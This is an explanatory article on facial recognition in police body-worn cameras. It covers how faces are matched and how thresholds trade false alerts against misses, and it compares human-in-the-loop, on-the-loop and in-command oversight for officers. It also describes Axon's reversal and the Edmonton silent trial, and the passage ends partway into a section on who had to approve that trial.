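# Facial recognition in police body-worn cameras: human oversight and officer training

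## How does a body-worn camera recognise faces?

A police body-worn camera is a small video recorder that an officer wears on the uniform, usually on the chest, to record encounters with the public. Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. More than 80% of American police agencies use body-worn cameras, according to the trade site Police1, and police in London began testing facial recognition on the street about a decade ago.

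Facial recognition in body cameras is newer than either technology alone. Axon, the dominant American supplier of body cameras, decided against combining them in 2019 after its ethics board found facial recognition too unreliable. The company changed course in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras with software that compares faces in the footage with a list of flagged people. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, could add the same function but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to proactively identify people, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Motorola did not rule out doing so later.

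Axon promises that a person will check every match. The effectiveness of that check depends on what information the person receives and when, so this section first follows one face through the system.

### From recording to alert

Facial recognition starts with the recording, which an officer can begin by pressing a button. Current cameras also start by themselves when the officer draws a gun or switches on the emergency lights, or when a nearby colleague's camera starts, according to Police1. In the Edmonton trial, the face search ran automatically whenever the camera was actively recording, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). A search could therefore begin without any decision by the officer wearing the camera, depending on how the force configures the system.

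Next, software looks through each video frame for regions that resemble a face and crops them out. It sometimes crops regions that contain no face and sometimes misses real faces. Almadan, Krishnan and Rattani (2020) filmed students with a chest-mounted camera for *BWCFace* and had to remove by hand the crops that contained no face. They also describe an earlier test that compared three detectors on 638 body-camera face images. The best reached 94% accuracy, and blurred, dark and partly hidden faces caused the errors. A face that the detector misses cannot produce any alert.

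A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template. In a follow-up study by Almadan and Rattani (2021), *Towards On-Device Face Recognition in Body-worn Cameras*, the list had 512 numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. No single number stands for a measurement such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. One company's algorithm can't use templates made by another's. A force that changes its algorithm has to make new templates from the original photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales.

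The watchlist is the set of face images against which the system searches, and the software has already made a template of each one. Comparing the new face with an entry is ordinary arithmetic. Both Wichita State University studies used a measure called cosine similarity:

$$sim(u,v) = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

The software compares the template of the face in the video, *u*, with a template from the watchlist, *v*. Each template is a list of 512 numbers. To calculate the similarity score, the software multiplies each number in *u* by the corresponding number in *v* and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so that only the proportions of the numbers affect the score. With lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3)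 score 0.

Commercial systems use different scales for the similarity score. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, describes thresholds between 0 and 1, with 0.6 in use in some British live systems. The phone app of London's Metropolitan Police has a scale up to 9,999. When officers tested it on a Telegraph journalist whose photograph had been loaded for the test, it returned 8,900, above the accepted threshold of 6,600, according to Cybernews' *Met Police test new facial recognition app that identifies suspects within seconds*. Cybernews wrongly calls the figure an "accuracy rating". The score measures how alike two faces look, so 8,900 does not mean an 89% chance that the match was correct. A stranger who looks like someone on the list can also score high.

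The threshold is the score above which the system issues an alert, reporting that a face resembles someone on the watchlist. Axon calls this a "resemblance notification". Someone has to choose the threshold, and every choice has drawbacks. In the example below, six people pass a camera, and three of them are on the watchlist. The scores are invented. Each is the person's highest score against any watchlist entry, which for the three listed people is their own photograph.

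| Person | On the watchlist? | Best score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.91 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| B | No | 0.72 | False alert | False alert | – |
| C | Yes | 0.68 | Alert | Alert | Missed |
| D | No | 0.58 | False alert | – | – |
| E | Yes | 0.55 | Alert | Missed | Missed |
| F | No | 0.34 | – | – | – |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system finds all three listed people but wrongly flags two others. At 0.80, it raises no false alerts but misses two of the three. No threshold gets everyone right, because B, who is not on the watchlist, resembles a listed person more closely than C resembles C's own photograph. C may have been looking down. A longer watchlist makes errors more likely, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it by chance.

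Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), writes in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the company tunes the system to make wrong identifications extremely rare, "even if that means it may occasionally miss someone" on the list. This seems right if the main worry is stopping an innocent person. It is less suited to the other purpose that police give for the cameras, which is to warn officers about dangerous people nearby. When the threshold for a match is high, an officer who gets no alert has learned very little about the person in front of them.

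### On the camera or in the cloud

The camera records the video, but every later step can run either on the device or on a remote server. In Edmonton, the images went to a cloud service for comparison, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). A server can run a large neural network and hold the watchlist in one place, but the officer needs a data connection, results take longer, and the camera has to send out images of bystanders' faces.

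Almadan and Rattani tested the alternative on phones, as a stand-in for a camera's modest processor. Making one template with a standard large network, ResNet-50, took 834 milliseconds on an iPhone XR. A much smaller network, LightCNN-9, needed 171. Those times are per face and leave out detection and comparison, so a busy pavement would add up. The small networks also paid for their speed. With both pictures taken in office light, the better of the two small LightCNN networks put the right person first 94% of the time, against 96% for ResNet-50. With one picture from the office and one from daylight it managed about 23%, and ResNet-50 between 84% and 94%. (The ResNet-50 figures came from earlier work, so the comparison is rough.)

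These phones and networks are old, and at least one vendor, AnyVision, has since claimed to run the whole process offline on an officer's body camera or smartphone. Its press release, published on Police1 as *Anyvision launches OnPatrol tactical AI-based surveillance offering for law enforcement*, contains no test results.

Where the matching runs affects the person who checks the match mostly by changing the delay and who can see the images. A server can send both images to a reviewer at a desk as easily as to the wearer, while an offline camera can show them only to the wearer.

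### Three kinds of search

British police distinguish three uses of the technology, described in the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event. Software compares a stored image, such as one from a shop's CCTV or a doorbell camera, with a database of arrest photographs and lists the most similar faces, which a trained operator then reviews. Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist in real time. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a particular person, usually with a phone, to identify them.

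The Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot of the phone version in November 2026. Its policy requires officers to take the picture openly and close enough to talk to the person, and the app returns only the highest-ranked match above the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*.

A body camera does not fit neatly into this scheme. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes the Edmonton trial as operator-initiated, but the officer there chose only when to record, not whose face to search. The software searched the face of anyone close enough to the officer, which could include a neighbour or a passer-by with no part in the call. For those people, the search is effectively live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises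 more facial recognition concerns* recalls that Fraser Sampson, a former British biometrics commissioner, said in 2023 that a body camera could help officers check hundreds if not thousands of people. A phone app that needs a separate photograph for each search would be unlikely to reach that scale.

Edmonton's police told the Associated Press that any future alerts would come only when officers were investigating or answering a call, not while they walked through a crowd. This would limit when searches happen, but bystanders at a call could still have their faces searched.

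Police can also run a retrospective search on the same footage weeks later. The campaign group Liberty is worried about this practice in Britain. A rule written for one kind of search may not cover the other.

### What differs from a fixed camera

Police can place a fixed camera where people walk towards the lens in decent light, at a roughly known distance. The College of Policing calls the area where faces can be captured well enough to search the zone of recognition. It notes that this zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, because many faces in the picture are too blurred or too small to search reliably. A body-worn camera's zone of recognition moves whenever the officer walks or turns.

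The resulting video is poorly suited to face recognition. *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement* (Corso, Alahi and colleagues, 2015) describes footage that shakes as the officer moves, sometimes shows mainly nearby objects or the ground, and often has something in front of the people in it. A chest-mounted camera also films a standing adult's face slightly from below, whereas a police mugshot is taken straight on.

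Recognition also depends on range. Body cameras have wide lenses because they are designed primarily to record a whole scene as evidence. The one in the Wichita State studies covered 170 degrees with a picture 1,920 pixels across and had no autofocus. If those pixels were spread evenly, there would be about 11 per degree, and a face 15 centimetres wide would span roughly 97 pixels at one metre, 48 at two and 24 at four. Real lenses do not spread pixels evenly and newer cameras may do better, but with any of them a face's width in pixels halves each time the distance doubles.

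Changes in lighting can reduce accuracy more than any of these factors. Almadan and colleagues filmed 132 students indoors and in daylight, 10 to 15 minutes apart. Networks trained on web photographs ranked the right student first in at most 34% of attempts when both pictures were taken in daylight, and in under 4% when the lighting differed. After extra training on body-camera pictures of 30 of the students, the best result rose to 99% in daylight, and Almadan and Rattani later reported up to 95% across the two kinds of lighting. Training on body-camera pictures can therefore partly correct the problem. However, the test was easier than police use, because the students cooperated and the two pictures were taken minutes apart, whereas a mugshot can be years old. Every student was also in the database, so the figures don't measure how often a stranger would set off a false alert. Axon told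 the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect every such system, and that they can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

The officer's situation also depends on the type of system. At a British live deployment, a system operator and an officer on the street both consider an alert, and they can decide to let the person walk on. An officer using the phone app has already stopped someone and has chosen to run the search, which takes about 25 seconds, according to a Metropolitan Police commander in LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. An officer wearing a body camera that gave live alerts might be alone, within arm's reach of the person and in the middle of an argument. To compare two small pictures, the officer would have to look away from the person's hands. If the alert included a warning that the person had a history of violence, taking time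 to check the match could feel riskier than acting on it.

Officers may not be able to tell whom an alert is about. Corso and colleagues warn that the camera's viewpoint is not necessarily the officer's, and a lens that covers 170 degrees will record people the wearer has not noticed. Axon has left open who would check the alerts, with Smith mentioning both "remote experts" and trained officers in the field.

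### Axon Body 5

Axon announced two versions of its newest camera, the Body 5, on 24 October 2026. Axon (2026) says both have 25 times the AI processing power of its earlier cameras, better low-light video, better connectivity and 20% more battery life. The Pro version adds memory for running several AI tools at once, louder speakers for live translation, and a second lens that focuses at close range.

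Axon does not list face matching as a feature. The most similar feature is the close-range lens, which officers can use to scan a driving licence and search for warrants, but Axon does not describe comparing the licence with the holder's face. The company also announced a set of safety features called Guardian. One of them detects a possible conflict, without identifying anyone, while a Body 4 or Body 5 is recording. It then sends an alert to Axon's operations software, where a person watches the live video and decides whether the officer needs help.

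The extra processing power does not show whether the camera will recognise faces. Axon says that it will support "current and future AI features", which could cover almost anything, and the Edmonton trial had already shown that a camera can recognise faces without it by sending them to a server. Better low-light video would presumably help a face search if Axon ever added one, but the company describes it as a way to capture clearer evidence. Axon has not yet said when the Body 5 or Guardian will be generally available.

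## What do human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command mean for the officer?

The human check that Axon promises is usually called a "human in the loop", whether the checker is the officer wearing the camera or someone at a desk. This is one of three terms for ways people can oversee an automated system, and the officer's role would differ under each.

### Where the terms come from

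The terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" were applied to weapons before the European Union applied them to artificial intelligence in general. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classifies robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire without human involvement. The US Air Force expected people to move from "in" to "on" the loop, where they would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

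The categories were hard to apply even then. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication said that a human operator certifies each target, which suggests a human in the loop. The writer P. W. Singer said the operator had only a veto and half a second to use it, and he thought few would challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's supervision is too limited to matter.

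In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, published voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The European Commission lists three approaches from the guidelines as ways to ensure proper oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person is able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: a person is able to intervene while engineers are designing the system, and to monitor it in operation.
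- Human-in-command: a person is able to oversee everything the system does, including its wider social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The guidelines concede that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

Definitions of these terms vary. The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the capability for intervention. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises the guidelines but refers to the intervention itself. An officer who could reject any alert but never looked at one would meet the guidelines' definition but not the Commission's. The European version of human-on-the-loop also includes work at the design stage, whereas the weapons version requires a person who can override the machine while it is running.

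Some writers exclude commanders from "human oversight". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, uses the term only for human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. A police chief who sets the rules would not count as an overseer under that definition, but would under the guidelines.

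For a police camera, the most useful distinction is what happens if nobody responds to an alert. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts or sends a notification by itself unless somebody steps in. A human in command decides whether, when and how the police use the system, and can stop it.

### One call under each arrangement

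The table shows how an invented call, with invented timings, would go under each arrangement, with two versions of human-in-the-loop. Neighbours report shouting in a flat. An officer arrives alone, and a man opens the door. A few seconds later the software finds that his face resembles a watchlist photograph whose entry is flagged "armed and dangerous", but he is not the man in the photograph.

| | In the loop: wearer checks | In the loop: remote reviewer checks | On the loop | In command |
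|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert first? | The officer at the door | A reviewer at a desk | The officer, with a supervisor at a desk seeing it at the same moment | Not the commander, who may see only monthly totals |
| What do they see? | Two small pictures and the flag | Two larger pictures, the similarity score and perhaps live video | The officer sees the flag, and the supervisor also sees both pictures | Proposed rules, test results and past errors |
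| How long do they have? | A few seconds, while dealing with the man | Perhaps 30 seconds before a warning comes too late | A second or two before the officer reacts | Weeks or months before the call |
| What can they refuse? | The match | The match, and with it the warning | The supervisor can withdraw the warning, and the officer can disregard it | The watchlist, the threshold, live alerts or the whole system |
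| What if they do nothing? | Nobody has approved the match, but the officer has seen the flag | The officer hears nothing | The warning stands | The existing settings stay in force |

A wearer who checks the match and rejects it still has to find out what the shouting was about, now with the words "armed and dangerous" in mind. The force's records might show an unanswered alert as unapproved, but the officer may have read and believed it and been too busy to answer. Unlike anyone at a desk, the wearer can ask the man his name or notice that he is far too short, which can settle a doubtful match better than a longer look at two photographs.

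A remote reviewer who rejects the alert spares the man all of this. The officer never learns that the software made a mistake, and judges him by what he does and what the people in the flat say. When the match is right, however, the officer spends the 30 seconds of checking next to a dangerous man without knowing it. Silence is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software found no match, that the reviewer rejected one, or that an alert is still in a queue. An officer who took silence as an all-clear would be making an "omission error", which Green describes as failing to act because an automated system gave no alert.

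The reviewer can also approve a false alert. The officer then has less reason to question it than if it had come straight from the software, because a colleague has approved it. Having two people check an alert therefore helps less than it seems to if the officer relies on the reviewer.

In the on-the-loop version, the supervisor might notice the mistake within ten seconds and send a correction. By then the officer could have stepped back, put a hand on a holster and shouted at the man to show his hands. The man, who has no idea why, may have shouted back, and withdrawing the alert can't undo that confrontation.

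A commander could have prevented the problem long before the call. One option was to rule out live alerts at domestic incidents, where an officer has little time to check anything. Another was to run the cameras in silent mode, which searches faces without giving the wearer any results. A third was to ask for a display that shows the two faces first and the danger flag only after someone has accepted the match. If no commander considered the matter, the existing settings determine what the officer at the door receives.

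### What happens before approval

Human-in-the-loop usually means that a person approves the match before anyone makes an arrest. This holds whether a remote reviewer or the officer wearing the camera checks the match. A remote reviewer also approves the alert before the officer receives it, but an officer who does the checking receives the alert before anyone has approved it. In that case, there is a human in the loop for the arrest but not for the alert.

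An officer learns of a flag before checking the match, and does not need approval to change posture, raise their voice or reach for a weapon in the meantime. During those seconds, a system that its maker describes as human-in-the-loop works as a human-on-the-loop system, with the officer trying to override their own first reaction. Experiments can measure how much alerts affect the use of force.

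In *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, published by the American think tank R Street, Seacrest and Snider (2025) imagine a patrol officer whose camera vibrates twice and beeps as she walks towards a small crowd. Within seconds, a system that combines her video with video from other cameras has flagged two people for arrest. The paper recommends that trained personnel make the final judgement, and in this scenario they still could. But the officer would form her first judgement at the beep, when she had only the alert to go on.

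The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also notes that a system that picks out people for arrest and search can do harm before a person intervenes. If police detain a suspect and release them after a human assessment, the suspect has still spent time in custody, even though the review worked.

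A facial recognition alert is partly comparable to a dispatcher's warning that an address has a history of violence, because both can be wrong and can put an officer on edge. A defender of the cameras could argue that the alert, like the dispatcher's warning, is only information and not automated policing. But a dispatcher normally starts from an address or a name that somebody has given, while the alert starts from a similarity score. If it goes straight to the wearer, nobody has checked whether it concerns the right person. Having a remote reviewer check it first makes it much more like a dispatcher's warning.

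Even if a person approves a result before anyone acts on it, the approval may be too quick to count as oversight. A witness before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons (openparliament.ca) used the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which someone looks over the machine's result for three to five seconds. The EDPS uses the same term. It recommends that organisations presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its advice, and that they put effective oversight in place. Its policing example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary introduced in 2017 to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

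Readers therefore learn little from the label "human-in-the-loop" until the force explains what the approval controls. It is more informative to ask any police force what can happen to a person between the alert and the approval.

### What the officer inherits from command

A force can use all three models at once. The Commission's definition of human-in-command includes the power "to establish levels of human discretion" while the system is in use. Commanders therefore decide whether there is a reviewer and what the officer wearing the camera may do without one.

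They also decide how many mistakes the reviewer and the wearer will have to deal with. In the earlier example of six people passing a camera, person B set off a false alert at a threshold of 0.65 but not at 0.80, so whoever chose the threshold determined whether an officer or reviewer had a mistake to catch, without ever seeing B's face.

The threshold also affects how carefully a reviewer can check each alert. Suppose that 200 cameras each send one alert an hour to a single reviewer. To keep up, the reviewer can spend an average of no more than 18 seconds on each. If the force lowers the threshold and the number of alerts doubles, the limit falls to nine seconds, even if the reviewer's instructions stay the same.

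Reviewers cannot catch some watchlist errors by comparing faces. If the man at the door is the person in the photograph, but the "armed and dangerous" flag dates from an incident fifteen years ago, a careful reviewer will accept the match and pass on a warning that may be badly out of date. Only the people who maintain the watchlist can correct the flag, so a force that reviews every match still needs somebody to review the list.

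Green would put most of the effort at the command level. He surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and then obtain public review and approval. A commander buying face-matching cameras would have to do this work to be more than nominally in command. The burden would move from the officer, who has seconds to notice a mistake, to the police force, which would have months to show that officers can notice mistakes.

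### When is oversight meaningful?

Seven of the 41 policies that Green surveyed call for "meaningful" human input. He found three ideas in them: the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh other evidence instead of depending on the algorithm. None gave a standard for judging whether a particular arrangement provides meaningful input. EDPS comes closer to a standard by calling oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm.

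*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The officer at the door has trouble meeting each condition.

Causal power is the ability to change what happens. The officer can decline to arrest the man, but can't undo a reaction to the flag. A remote reviewer has more causal power, but only if the software holds the alert back until the reviewer answers. Formal permission to intervene is not enough either. EDPS describes Polish job centres where, between 2014 and 2019, advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A reviewer who expected a reprimand for rejecting a true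 "armed and dangerous" alert would be in a similar position.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the system and the consequences of intervening. The wearer can see the man but gets only a glance at the pictures, while the reviewer can study the pictures but might not see the man's height or hear him give his name. Neither can judge an alert well without knowing how often alerts are false. An explanation from the software would not necessarily help. EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. Officers may behave differently from clinicians, but the result is a reason not to assume that a note such as "strong match around the eyes" would make an officer more careful.

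*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises self-control as requiring the overseer to act autonomously and keep their attention on the task. The officer wearing the camera is weakest on this requirement. Under the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), people should have no other tasks while they are overseeing a system. The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a legal standard, but the reasoning applies to anyone. An officer at a domestic call always has other tasks, whereas a reviewer at a desk can meet the condition if the force does not also have them answering the radio. The checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift.

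Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Most officers presumably do not want to frighten an innocent man, but they also want to go home uninjured. To an officer at the door, accepting a false warning may seem to require only some extra caution, while rejecting a true one could get the officer killed, so even a well-meaning officer has a reason to accept doubtful matches. A remote reviewer is not in danger but may also be inclined to accept them to protect a colleague.

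An employer's priorities can also affect whether reviewers accept a match. The EDPS reports a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a police force praises reviewers for speed or for the number of wanted people found, it should expect them to accept more matches.

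### A test that a police force could run

The four conditions explain why a check might fail, but a force could satisfy an inspector on all of them and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The simplest observable test is the share of false alerts that people reject before anyone is stopped:

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{\text{false alerts rejected before anyone is stopped}}{\text{all false alerts}}$$

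If the system produces 40 false alerts and reviewers reject 30 in time, the share of false alerts rejected in time is 75%. In the other ten cases, an officer mistakes the person in front of them for someone else.

The force should also count how many true alerts the reviewer accepts, because a reviewer who rejected every alert would score 100% on the share of false alerts rejected. In the invented results below, three reviewers each see the same 50 alerts, of which 40 are false and 10 are true.

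| Reviewer | False alerts rejected | True alerts accepted | All alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the faces carefully | 30 of 40 (75%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Mostly guesses | 25 of 40 (63%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Rejects everything | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The last column is the override frequency, one of the measures EDPS suggests. It is easy to collect, but it can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who guesses. EDPS also lists the error detection rate, which is close to the share caught and much more useful here.

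It is hard to know which alerts were false. If a reviewer accepts a match and an officer stops the person, the police will often find out who it is, but if the reviewer rejects the match, the person walks away and nobody learns whether the rejection was right. Ordinary records therefore show the false alerts that reviewers accepted far better than the ones they caught. One solution is to plant alerts that the force already knows to be true or false. EDPS recommends running such tests regularly, wherever this can be done without affecting individuals, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond.

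That proviso is easier to meet with a remote reviewer than with an officer wearing the camera. A force can put a false match in a reviewer's queue, see whether the reviewer rejects it, and make sure it never reaches an officer. But it can't send a fake "armed and dangerous" warning to an officer at a real front door, because that could endanger the person behind the door. It can safely test how officers check alerts only in exercises, where they may guess that the alerts are part of the test.

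"Before anyone is stopped" also needs adapting for body cameras. Unlike an officer at a fixed camera, the officer at a domestic call is already talking to the man when the alert arrives, so there is no later stop to prevent. The deadline has to be the moment the officer starts treating the man as the person on the watchlist. The camera may well have recorded that moment. If the force logs the times of the alert and the rejection, an auditor can check the video between them to see whether the officer had already drawn a weapon.

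## What did the Edmonton trial test?

Edmonton's police were the first in the world to try Axon's face-matching cameras, six years after Axon decided not to sell them. The objections behind that decision help show what a trial would need to find out.

### Axon's pause and return

In 2018 Axon set up an outside ethics board to advise it on AI products for the police. The board's eleven members had backgrounds in fields including computer science, civil liberties and policing, but the board could not veto a product. In its first public verdict on a technology, the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), it opposed face matching on body cameras.

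The board understood that the software did badly on body-camera video, where it both matched the wrong people and missed the right ones. It also did worse with people of colour, women and young people. The board considered figures such as "99% accurate" meaningless unless the seller specified the distance, the light and whether the camera was moving. It preferred separate rates for false alerts and misses, because which error matters more depends on the use. For a small "most wanted" list drawn up by local police, it thought false alerts might reasonably be the greater concern, because they could prime an officer for a hostile encounter with an innocent person.

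The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching at all, but Axon made a narrower commitment that left room for research and for selling the technology later. Smith said the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" and that its AI team would keep evaluating the technology, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), a news report on phys.org. In *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019), the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, described the commitment more broadly as an agreement to keep face recognition out of Axon's products.

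Axon returned to the idea on 2 December 2025. Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that the rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police wanted it. He also cited a Pew survey in which 78% of American adults believed facial recognition could help find missing people and 74% believed it could help solve crimes faster. Those answers don't show whether people would accept it in body-worn cameras. Smith gave no error rates for body-camera video or for different groups of people, although error rates were the board's main objection.

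The board had planned to return to the question once the technology met its conditions. But Barry Friedman, its former chair, and seven other members resigned in 2022 over a Taser-equipped drone, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith says Axon now takes advice from an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council.

His post also made six commitments, including the promises to tune the system against wrong identifications and to have a person review every alert. Axon also promised that:

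- each police force will choose its own watchlist by a clear process, and the system will immediately discard any face that resembles nobody on it;
- the system will always present a match as a fallible lead, however high its score;
- standards will become stricter as the technology gets closer to real-time use;
- Axon will share information about each stage of testing.

None of the six commitments includes a numerical target for a trial to meet. The commitment on real-time use matters most to the officer wearing the camera, because it implies that live alerts must meet a stricter standard than matches reviewed later at a station.

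Motorola was still holding back from face matching on body cameras when the trial began, citing its ethical principles. Its statement covered only "proactive identification", however, so Motorola could still sell face searches of stored footage. Axon had beaten Motorola the year before in a bid to supply body cameras to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Motorola may lose more contracts without face matching if police forces come to expect it.

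### How the trial worked

Smith said Axon chose Edmonton because its police force was a long-standing partner that already used facial recognition. The force uses NEC software to search a mugshot database it shares with Calgary's police, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. These searches are retrospective and for criminal investigations, so they would have given the force experience of reviewing matches at a desk, but not of sending alerts to officers on patrol.

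Up to 50 officers wore the new cameras from 3 December 2025, and the trial was due to finish at the end of the month. It ran only in daylight, which lasts less than eight hours a day in Edmonton in December, so it could show little about calls at night. When officers responding to a call switched their cameras from passive mode to higher-resolution active recording, the face search ran automatically.

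The system compared the face of everyone within about 13 feet (four metres), according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, which drew on reporting by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. A face at that distance would be roughly 24 pixels wide on the older research camera described earlier, though Edmonton's cameras may have captured more detail.

The watchlist had two parts. One contained 6,341 people with a safety flag such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk". The other contained 724 people wanted on warrants for serious crimes such as murder, aggravated assault and robbery. If nobody was in both, the system searched for 7,065 people, about nine in ten of them because of a flag. This was very different from the small "most wanted" list that Axon's board had discussed. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI,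 told the Associated Press that the company wanted to target "folks with serious offenses", but the flags came from people's previous interactions with the police, which didn't necessarily lead to convictions.

Biometric Update's label "operator-initiated" fits the trial poorly because the search covered everyone in range. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, warned that the cameras might scan anyone who walked past a participating officer. That fairly describes what happened during a recording, but the search did not run while the camera was in passive mode.

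The cameras ran in silent mode, so the officers wearing them did not learn of any match. Specially trained officers reviewed the possible matches afterwards. The Edmonton Police Service said it would delete the still images after the test but keep the original video under its usual rules.

In April 2026, CBC obtained documents and emails showing that the trial's matching software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose system Essex Police in England had also used. In December, Axon had declined to name its supplier. The documents also showed that a "critical fault" had stopped all matching for a week of the planned 29 days. The police asked to extend the trial by three weeks, into January, but Biometric Update could not find out whether they received permission.

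An outage during a silent trial only loses data, but if officers were receiving live alerts, it would be one more possible reason for a camera not to give one. A force would therefore need a way to tell wearers that the search has stopped working.

Ben Henderson, chair of the Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, said the police would report on the trial before going any further. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no published results, but they did not cover the commission's own papers. In August 2026, the Edmonton Police Service's *Body Worn Video Cameras*, a page of answers for the public, still stated that the cameras had no facial recognition "built into" them. The force may not have updated the page, but the statement could also be literally true, because the matching took place on a server.

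### What a silent trial can measure

No officer wearing a camera received an alert, so the trial could not test whether an officer in the street would oversee the system well. It could test the software and the later review, though both tests depended on how the police checked the answers.

| Question | Could the trial answer it? |
|---|---|
| How often does the software flag the wrong person? | Yes, where the police know who the person really was |
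| How often does it miss someone on the watchlist? | Yes, if someone searches the recordings for listed people |
| Do reviewers at a station catch false alerts? | Yes, if the police check their answers against other evidence |
| Could a reviewer do so during a live call? | Only if the police set a realistic time limit |
| Would the wearer notice an alert and reject a false one? | No |
| Would an alert change how the wearer treats someone? | No |

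To check whether a reviewer was right, the police need evidence other than the two pictures, such as a name that the officer confirmed at the scene. A stranger who looks enough like someone on the watchlist to trigger an alert may also fool the reviewer, and if the police treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth, they will count that false alert as a correct match.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers accepted 70 matches. Officers had confirmed the identities of 50 of these people, and 45 of them were correctly matched to the watchlist, so the reviewers made at least five mistakes. If the other 20 were bystanders whom nobody identified, the reviewers could have made anywhere from 5 to 25 mistakes, or 7% to 36% of the matches they accepted. The uncertainty would be greatest for bystanders, who had no part in the call and no reason to give an officer their name.

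To count misses, someone would have to find recordings in which officers dealt with a listed person and check whether the software had raised an alert. The police deleted the still images but kept the video, so this would still be possible.

The reviewers also had an easier job than anyone would have during a live call, because they were not facing the person in the picture and no officer was waiting for their answer. Axon told the Associated Press that it was testing partly to learn what training and oversight reviewers need. The trial could have taught Axon something about reviewers who work after the event, but much less about officers who check alerts in the field.

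The trial could reveal little about safety, its main justification. Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent who presented it, hoped that alerts would eventually prompt officers to call for assistance when a dangerous person was nearby. The police could count the calls at which a flagged person was present, which would give the maximum number at which a correct alert might have helped. The real number would be lower, because officers sometimes already know who they are dealing with. The recordings also can't show whether a warning would have made an officer more careful or more aggressive.

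Silent mode was still a sensible way to begin. There were no published figures on how often the software would be wrong on an Edmonton street in winter, and a false alert can't start a confrontation if no officer receives it. Good results would be a reason to test alerts with camera-wearing officers in staged calls, but not enough to justify live alerts on patrol.

### Who had to approve it?

Silent mode protected people from an officer's reaction to a false alert, but the cameras still ran facial recognition searches on them. This helps explain why the police and Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, disagreed about whether the trial could go ahead.

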